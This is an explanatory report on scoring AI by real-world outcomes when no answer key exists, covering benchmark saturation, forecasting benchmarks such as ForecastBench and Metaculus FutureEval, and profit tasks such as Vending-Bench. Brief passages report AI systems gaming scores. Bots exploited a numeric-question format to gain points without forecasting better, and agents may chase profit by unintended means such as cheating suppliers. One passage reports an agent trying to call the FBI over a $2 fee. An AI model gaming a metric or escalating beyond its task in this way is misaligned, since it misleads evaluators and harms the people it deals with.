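# Evaluating AI by real-world outcomes when no one knows the right answer in advance

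## What is an evaluation without an answer key?

In most tests of artificial intelligence, designers give a model a fixed set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and count how often its output matches the known correct answers. In an evaluation without an answer key, they give the AI a goal to pursue or ask it to predict something nobody knows yet, then score it by what happens afterwards.

In a typical evaluation, the correct answer is on file before any model sees the question. One worked example comes from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a testing company's version of a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. In some population, 1 person in 400 has a cancer that strikes only people with two copies of a certain gene variant, and the task is to find the share of the population that carries one copy and stays healthy. If the variant makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene, then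 under the textbook assumption of random mating q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20, and the share of people with exactly one copy is 2 × 19/20 × 1/20 = 38/400. This matches the answer on file, option D of four.

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI in charge of real shops and cafés, has a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit. Each business started with $1,000 (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). Nobody at Andon Labs could have written down the right business or the largest possible profit beforehand.

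### Terms

An *answer key* is the set of correct answers that a benchmark's designers have before they run the test. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the designers have the fix that human programmers made, and they grade a model's fix with the tests that came with the human fix. An *outcome-scored evaluation* has no answer key, and its score depends on what happens after the AI acts or makes a prediction.

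The *construct* is the ability that designers want to measure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity, such as votes or revenue, that stands in for what they care about. In the profit task, the construct is something like skill at running a business, and the proxy is the balance after a few days of trading. A good business can lose money in its first week, so the balance may not reflect that skill. Tests with answer keys have the same problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the tests.

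An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a bank card. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a *run* is one complete attempt at the task by one agent. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests agents on a set of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its scaffold gives each model a command line, a text editor, persistent memory, a to-do list and a readout of the remaining time and money. The model can also hand parts of the work to subagents. Each run covers one problem and stops when the agent has settled it, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

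### Why the answer may be missing

Sometimes the answer is missing because the event has not happened yet. Nobody knows in April who will win a golf tournament in June, but by the end of June there will be a single correct answer that anyone can look up. The designers of a forecasting test only have to make sure the model gives its forecast before the result is out, and then wait.

In other cases nobody has solved the problem. A mathematical conjecture is already true or false, but no scheduled event will reveal which. Such problems can still serve as tests because checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of these problems, each with its own checking program. One problem was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1 and −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places.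 A computer can confirm that property in moments. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, based on a report that credited three people and the model Claude.

In other cases, the goal has no single right answer. For example, thousands of different businesses could turn $1,000 into $1,500. Even after the designers see how much an agent made, they still don't know how much it could have made. A score on such a task means little without a comparison, such as the result of another agent, a person, or a policy of leaving the money in the bank.

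These conditions can occur together. The profit task has no single right answer and also depends on events that have not happened.

### Where the verdict comes from

Without a key, something else has to supply the score. Designers have drawn on at least six sources.

- Events: the tournament ends, and the forecast turns out to have been good or bad.
- Money: in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and a profit or loss at the end of the week.
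- Audiences: in the AI Village, which the organization AI Digest runs, agents have pursued goals such as gaining subscribers for a newsletter, as Kapoor and colleagues recount in an essay of the same title.
- Gatekeepers, meaning people or institutions with the power to accept or refuse a piece of work: Apple's reviewers decide whether an agent's app enters the App Store.
- Proofs: in FrontierMath Erdős a program checks every logical step of a submission and accepts either a proof of the conjecture or a proof of its negation.
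- Lab tests: a chemist makes a molecule that an AI designed and measures whether it sticks to its target.

### Why designers turned to such tests

One reason is that the best models now score close to the maximum on older tests. The full GPQA benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with more than half an hour of web access per question got 34% right, while experts who had or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65%. On Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and guessing scores 25%. By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's leaderboard had reached 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models.

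The usual word for this is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the top models: their scores lie so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that the differences could be noise. They turn this into an index. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth best, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. Then

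R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the saturation index is S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is tiny compared with the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. If the gap is several times the noise, S is near 0. For the standard error they use

SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n,

where n is the number of questions. The textbook formula would divide by n. They take the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because of their size.

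On the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, for example, the best score is 95.45% and the fifth best is 93.94%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 8.4 points. R is therefore about 0.18 and S about 0.97, which Akhtar and colleagues label very high (0.9 and up).

They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, and 29 scored 0.7 or above. That count depends on the index using the square root of n. If n is used instead, the index for GPQA Diamond drops to about 0.64, which is only moderate, and in their sensitivity check just 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is less certain than it sounds.

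Some obvious remedies for saturation did not seem to help. Benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four secret ones, too few to settle much. The comparison between multiple-choice and free-form answers had a larger sample, 28 against 31, and also showed no meaningful difference. A free-form question can still have an answer key, so changing the format does not by itself remove the key. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation is not a fault in itself, since models clustered near the top of a valid benchmark may have mastered the task. Even then, the benchmark no longer helps anyone choose between those models.

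The other reason is that, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, once designers have specified a task precisely enough to grade it automatically, developers can also train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader assigns a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely. A benchmark provides the tasks and the grader, which are most of what this procedure needs. Kapoor and colleagues observe that Harbor, a leading platform for evaluations, is also a platform for training. Keeping the test questions out of the training data does not fully solve the problem, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses "benchmaxxing", a term for chasing high scores while models lag at the underlying abilities.

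Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For instance, a model that always guesses gains points on multiple-choice medical questions but becomes a worse aid to a doctor.

Removing the answer key deals with part of this, because no model can have memorized an answer that did not exist when its training ended. Epoch AI makes this point about its 68 Erdős problems, all of which were open in August 2026. By October 29 its list showed solutions to 17 of them, and those solutions could now enter the training data of later models. Goodhart's law still applies, because developers can train models to increase profit, votes or subscriber counts, and agents can pursue these measures in ways the designers never wanted.

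Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. An agent that could do a job may fail because it encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or reaches a limit on how often it may use a service. In a suite of several hundred tasks, nobody has time to step in and clear such obstacles. Some experiments also cost too much to repeat hundreds of times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one, in which agents wrote a large piece of software, at about $20,000.

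### A recipe for harder tests

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declares the old formula for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. Under that formula, tasks were text-only, took an expert a few hours at most, had easily graded answers, and were things that human experts did better than AI. It proposes giving up at least one of these four features.

Only some of these changes remove the answer key. Epoch AI's staff went beyond text-only tasks by laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, showing models a photograph of them and the manual, and asking in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. This test is harder, but the manual still contains the answers. Longer tasks can also have an answer key. For example, an agent may need weeks to rebuild a program whose correct behavior is already known.

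Designers can move further from an answer key by giving up easy grading. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Olympiad problems have known solutions, but using existing judges was new for AI testing. Epoch AI's further suggestions, such as winning a best-paper award or a short-story contest, have no known solution. If designers drop the requirement that humans outperform AI on the task, there may be no one who could write an answer key. This is the case for open mathematical problems and for optimization tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, where scores can exceed the best human result.

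Epoch AI wants to keep reasoning benchmarks alongside tests with practical consequences. When an agent fails at a long real-world task, narrower tests can show whether faulty reasoning was the cause.

### Open-world evaluations

What Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations overlap with outcome-scored ones and are easily confused with them. An open-world evaluation is a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, which researchers run a few times and judge largely by reading the agent's logs. Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations by their overall pattern across five dimensions, none of which is decisive alone. The table applies these dimensions to a C compiler written by AI agents and to a typical forecasting benchmark. A C compiler is a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents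 write this one from scratch.

| Dimension | C compiler | Forecasting benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: live users and services, or a sandbox? | Sandbox | Real events, but the model only states probabilities |
| Complexity and duration: days or weeks of human work? | Yes | No, usually minutes or hours per question |
| Number of tasks | One | Many, often hundreds |
| Human intervention during the run? | Yes | No |
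| Method: close reading of logs, or one aggregate number? | Mostly close reading | One average score |

Kapoor and colleagues count the compiler as an open-world evaluation despite the sandbox. It is much less clear whether it was scored by outcomes. The compiler passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, a standard C compiler, but the correct behavior of those test programs was known in advance, so the tests were close to an answer key. It also compiled the Linux kernel and the game Doom, which is closer to a real-world result, though other compilers had done both long before. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench are the reverse case. They have no answer key when the model responds, but they are short-form, automatic and large, and only the events being forecast are open-world.

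SWE-bench has an answer key, even though Kapoor and colleagues call it an "outcome-only" agent benchmark. They mean that graders check the finished work and ignore how the agent produced it.

Open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce and poorly suited to ranking models, but some are fully outcome-scored. In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's submission process. They read the logs to see how the agent worked, but Apple's reviewers decided whether it succeeded, and they approved the app ten days later.

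## How can a forecast be scored when nobody knows the answer yet?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check it against what happens, but a single event can hardly show that a model's stated probability was wrong, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Designers therefore average scores over many questions. They also need a scoring method that forecasters can't exploit by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

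### The Brier score

The usual choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. Let f be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score on one question is (f − o)², and the score on a whole test is the average.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to an interest-rate cut, 70% to a ceasefire and 20% to a hurricane, and only the rate cut happens. Its scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.18. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so the model did somewhat better than a forecaster who knew nothing. The ceasefire forecast accounts for about nine-tenths of its total error.

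Now suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states f. The score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the forecaster states, and (f − p)² is smallest when f = p, so forecasters do best by stating exactly what they believe. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |f − o|, isn't a proper score, although it looks like a more natural measure. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show that its expected value is p + f(1 − 2p), a straight line in f, where p is the probability the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an error of 0.42 by forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

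Brier scores from different tests are also hard to compare because of the leftover term p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. On a test full of near-certainties, even forecasters with no particular skill get good scores.

### Backtests and live questions

Designers can collect many scores quickly by running a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events it supposedly hasn't heard of. If a model's training data ended in 2022, they can ask whether anyone will detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023 and score the reply at once.

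The answer can still leak to a model through its training data or a search tool. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's knowledge cutoff is usually estimated from the first and largest stage of training, and that later stages may add newer facts. An agent with a search tool may find an article written after the event. Date filters remove many such pages, but websites update old articles and search engines get dates wrong.

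Backtests also become outdated when new models are trained on data from after the questions resolved. An earlier research team used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and by the time Karger and colleagues wrote, the newest models had training data from after that period. Developers can also tune a system to the known outcomes.

Questions that are still open avoid these problems, but as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes, the results can take months or longer to come in. Live tests also can't be repeated exactly, because an agent run on the same question a month later has an extra month of news to draw on.

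### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a live test that the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, launched in 2024. It has two kinds of question.

Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, websites where people bet on events or pool their predictions. The designers prefer heavily traded questions, which tend to be better written. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

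A program writes dataset questions by filling in a template with figures from a public source. The sources cover armed conflict and protest (ACLED), economic statistics (FRED and DBnomics), share prices (Yahoo Finance) and facts listed on Wikipedia. One question was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. Another was whether the Philippines would see more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The source used to create each question also provides the answer later, so nobody has to write or judge these questions by hand.

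At launch the question bank had 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions. Every night a program adds new questions and removes resolved ones, and a small language model sorts the questions by topic and discards poor ones. Every two weeks the program draws a sample for a new round. A round originally had 1,000 questions and now has 500, split evenly between market and dataset questions.

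Half of the original 1,000 items were pairs of questions. The model had to give a probability for each combination of outcomes, including both events happening and neither. Karger and colleagues give the example of a record high for the American stock market and an American recession. Because these events are related, a model can't just multiply its separate forecasts, as it could for a record high and Spain winning the World Cup.

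AI teams have 24 hours to reply, which makes it impractical for people to fill in the answers themselves. Each market question requires one forecast, while each dataset question requires up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years away.

Scoring then runs every night. For dataset questions, the program compares the forecast with the latest figures once the date arrives. For market questions, it uses the website's official resolution. Under the original rules, it gave unresolved market questions a provisional score based on the crowd's forecast from the day before. If a model forecast 30% and the crowd forecast 40%, the provisional score was 0.01. This measures agreement with the crowd, and Karger and colleagues defend it by arguing that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the date gets closer.

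### The comparison in 2024

Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to members of the public, to 17 language models and to superforecasters, who are people chosen for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data and code, reports that there were 39 superforecasters and that their forecasts date from July 21, 2024.

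The median superforecaster forecast was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001). If the two had been equally accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The leading models of the day, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median public forecast, even when they were given news articles and, on market questions, the crowd's forecast.

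In this direct comparison, people and models answered the same questions on the same date. ForecastBench has published no superforecaster forecasts since, and every later comparison has needed statistical methods to link those older forecasts to the models' newer ones.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The institute estimates how hard each question was, subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score on the question, and averages the differences.

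The difficulty of a market question can be measured by the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 20% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 30% has a squared error of 0.49 and scores 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one term for the forecaster's skill, one for the question's difficulty, and noise. Suppose superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.02 on questions from 2026. The calculation then puts model B 0.01 behind the superforecasters, even though the two never answered the same question.

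That only works if model A is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. Its knowledge becomes outdated, which could make model B look better than it is. The institute limits this problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

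Dominus works through the superforecasters' market score. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. On these they had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The superforecasters probably beat the market, but their edge could be close to zero.

The public leaderboard doesn't show −0.0173. Since March 2026 it has used the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores being better. To get it, the program adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was 0.076935 in August. It then takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100:

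−0.0173 + 0.076935 = 0.059635
(1 − √0.059635) × 100 = 75.6.

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50 on unadjusted scores, and perfect foresight gives 100. The index is not the percentage of questions someone got right. As Kučinskas and colleagues explain, a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of 51.

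Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, and corrected this after readers objected. With a single question, the index is just the distance |f − o|, reversed so that a higher score is better, which encourages forecasters to overstate their certainty. The problem nearly disappears with more questions. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to reporting honest probabilities, and ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before taking the square root.

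A more practical difficulty is that the index can change when nobody's forecasts have. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because harder questions had raised the pool's average difficulty by 37%. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Average difficulty also affects percentage comparisons. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters', based on Brier scores of roughly 0.059 and 0.039. If both scores are raised to reflect August's higher average difficulty, the same absolute gap makes the AI's error only about a third larger. The adjusted scores are safer to quote because they don't shift with the pool's average difficulty.

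### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. (These scores have the average difficulty added back in, so a forecaster who always says 50% again scores 0.25.) The public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd place in a year. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

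GPT-4.5 had an advantage because its prompt included market prices, which it mostly copied. Other entries did more of their own research. The institute had opened the test to outside teams, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the two that were tied for second place in January 2026. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and its usual search tools, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The company Cassi's system broke a question into smaller ones, searched for news on each and combined forecasts from several models. Both scored 0.017 worse than the superforecasters.

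By March, the institute's projected date for parity had slipped to March 2027 on the Brier score, or May 2027 on the Brier Index. The two dates came from the same data and differ only because the index uses a square root, so a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

The models matched superforecasters on dataset questions sooner, in May 2026. On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For each leading system, the institute had tested whether it could rule out that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.14 means that, if there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 14% of the time. Researchers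 usually want less than 5% before they conclude that a difference is real.

A high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally, so half of the superforecasters' score depends on those 57 market questions. Still, the change from 2024 is large, and three developers had entries in this group, so it doesn't depend on one lucky system.

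On market questions alone, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters. In August, Cassi's adjusted market score was −0.0220, compared with −0.0173 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the Forecasting Research Institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and that results could shift as more questions resolve.

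### The dispute over the human forecasts

Good Judgment has made the fullest criticism. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it benefits if people keep forecasting better than AI, but its objections still deserve an answer.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites controlled trials in which teams beat individuals, and says that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. It also says that about eight people on average forecast each question, while even its most basic commissions use 16 or more.

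The institute acknowledges that its superforecaster results are old, and planned a new round for the fall of 2026. Their age matters less for market questions, because the adjustment compares each forecaster with market prices at the time, which for the superforecasters means 2024 prices. This assumes that prices are about as accurate now as they were then. If traders have started using AI and prices have improved, today's systems are being compared with a harder benchmark than the superforecasters were.

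The objection about teams is harder to answer with ForecastBench's data. The human score is a median of several people's forecasts. That median is usually better than a typical individual's forecast, but it probably isn't the best that superforecasters could do, so an AI that matches it wouldn't necessarily match an organized team.

Another objection is that, with so many AI entries, one could pass the human score by chance. New systems join every two weeks, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected this to happen eventually. Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, for an edge over the market. About 90 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real edge, about two would still look significantly better by chance, and exactly two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. After a correction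 for the number of tests, neither result is statistically significant. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis.

This weakens the claim that an AI has overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. It has less effect on the claim that they are roughly equal, because that claim depends little on the exact order at the top.

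Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Developers now know the dataset templates and sources and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters in 2024 had no such chance to prepare. Many of the questions suit a machine that can process long tables of past figures. Good Judgment says this is true even of some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients want to know about new political crises for which there is little data.

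Dominus checked a narrower version of this objection. Forecasters find it easier to beat the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of prices in the humans' questions could have raised or lowered their score. Correcting for the mix changed the score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check didn't cover subject matter, though, and Good Judgment seems to be right about that, since ForecastBench contains many questions that nobody would hire a superforecaster to answer.

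Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market, on whose prices it relied heavily, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters held at 100% while the AI dipped below 90%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 100% scores only 0.01 better than one of 90% if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it takes many such decisions to show that the extra confidence was skill.

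As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published results from the new superforecaster round. On November 19, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had recently talked to people there, still linked to the July post as evidence of parity.

### Metaculus: people and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids a fixed human baseline in its FutureEval program by recruiting people again for each comparison. *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard of models that all get the same prompt, tournaments where developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes, and a group of human professionals who answer some of the same questions.

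*FutureEval Spring Results* gives the method in detail. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions that counted. Ten Metaculus Pros, forecasters with excellent records on the site, answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots could forecast only in the final hour and a half, and could not see what the Pros had said. Forecasting later may have helped the bots a little, since a Pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast had older news.

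Metaculus compared two teams. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot into the team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members'. If b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened, the bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(b / h).

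A score of zero means a tie. If the bots forecast an 80% chance and the Pros 90%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −12 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.2/0.1) = +69 if it doesn't. Logarithmic scores are also strictly proper, but they penalize confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. In the spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the overall result was close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

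| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The Pros' lead was so small that it could easily be noise. In July, Good Judgment had supported its case by citing the Pros' large lead in every quarterly contest, but that argument no longer holds. These comparisons use fresh human forecasts and identical questions, and they support the same conclusion as ForecastBench. However, Metaculus's Pros are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, and about a hundred questions a season are too few to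 rule out a small lead for either side.

Individual rankings look better for the humans. In the spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In the summer, they still took the first four and six of the top ten. The teams were closer, probably in part because the Pros had already learned from one another, so combining their forecasts added less. Combining helped the bots, but only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best.

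FutureEval also has questions that ask for a number or a choice among several options, which ForecastBench did not offer. The numeric questions created a new way to gain points without forecasting better. Some quantities, such as aircraft deliveries, can only be whole numbers. Bots that submitted forecasts through code could put a spike of probability on every whole number and nothing in between, while people had to draw a curve on a screen. When Metaculus noticed this, it converted such questions to a different format.

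Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which bots compete with anyone who signs up. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot run by Metaculus itself placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Many people answer only a few questions, which makes these ranks look better than they are. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the spring questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

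Specialized systems did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring cup, and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on August 20, while it was still running. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

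### Questions that never resolve

All these tests need an event that either happens or doesn't, which some of the most useful forecasts lack. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, nobody can ever score the answer. About a year before he wrote, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

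Forecasts about cause and effect are harder to score. Even if the Democrats win and the market crashes, the victory may not have caused the crash, because a weak economy could have led to both. To score these forecasts, the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. They can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can't replay an election this way, so results from the game apply outside it only if AI has about the same trouble with causal questions in both settings.

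An average score over many subjects can also hide poor forecasts in one of them. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, so that forecast's Brier score is 0.90, almost the worst possible. As one of 250 market questions, though, it would add less than 0.004 to the average.

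## What happens when AI agents are told to make a profit?

An agent told to make a profit has to find something to sell and someone to buy it, whereas a forecaster only has to state a probability and wait. The agent's score is the money it has left at the end. Unlike a test with 198 questions, profit has no fixed maximum for the best models to reach. But two agents can finish with the same balance even if one sold a good product and the other cheated its suppliers.

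Andon Labs has tried this kind of test in a simulation, in an office shop and on the open internet.

### A simulated vending machine

In the first version of Vending-Bench, an agent ran a virtual vending machine. It ordered stock, set prices and managed its cash over many simulated days. According to elizaOS, an open-source project that rebuilt the test from Andon Labs' paper, the score was the agent's final net worth, which included its cash, the takings still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

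No single day's work is hard, but it is hard to keep doing it sensibly for months, and models sometimes lost track of what they were doing. On the podcast Latent Space, the hosts mention a case in which Claude tried to call the FBI over the machine's $2 daily charge.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for one simulated year, starting with $500. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money in 250 days and go out of business soon afterwards.

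Andon Labs made this version harsher after running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Reliable suppliers can go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The company also changed the score, and it warns the agent in the instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Suppose the year ends with $300 in the bank, $50 in coins in the machine and $120 of unsold stock. The agent would score $300 instead of the $470 it would have scored under the old rule, so it has to run down its stock before the year ends.

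A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. A slide from the conference AI Engineer (2026) lists 2,000 turns for a run and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks. The agent can't see a whole year of trading at once because the software trims the conversation to 69,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it depends on its own notes for anything older, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test. Under the instructions, the agent also pays $100 per million tokens it writes.

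The latest scores come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also covers what some of the models cost to run.

| Model | Average final balance | Computing cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
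| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

These are averages of five or six runs, so small gaps mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of $1,074 either way on Astra's score alone. Larger gaps are more convincing. Grok 4.3, an older model, averaged $35, barely better than an agent that did nothing.

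The best model's $16,484 is about a quarter of what a good strategy could earn on the second version of the test, by Andon Labs' estimate. Andon Labs calculated that such a strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, assuming $206 a day for 302 days. Models compare better with the human baseline on the first version, where IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that they earned thousands of dollars against the human's $844.

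Andon Labs could make such an estimate because it built the market. Each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which determines how quickly sales fall as the price rises. If a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by about 15%. The formulas that determine the best sequence of decisions for a year exist before the run starts, although nobody has written that sequence down. This makes the simulation closer to a test with an answer key than a real shop is.

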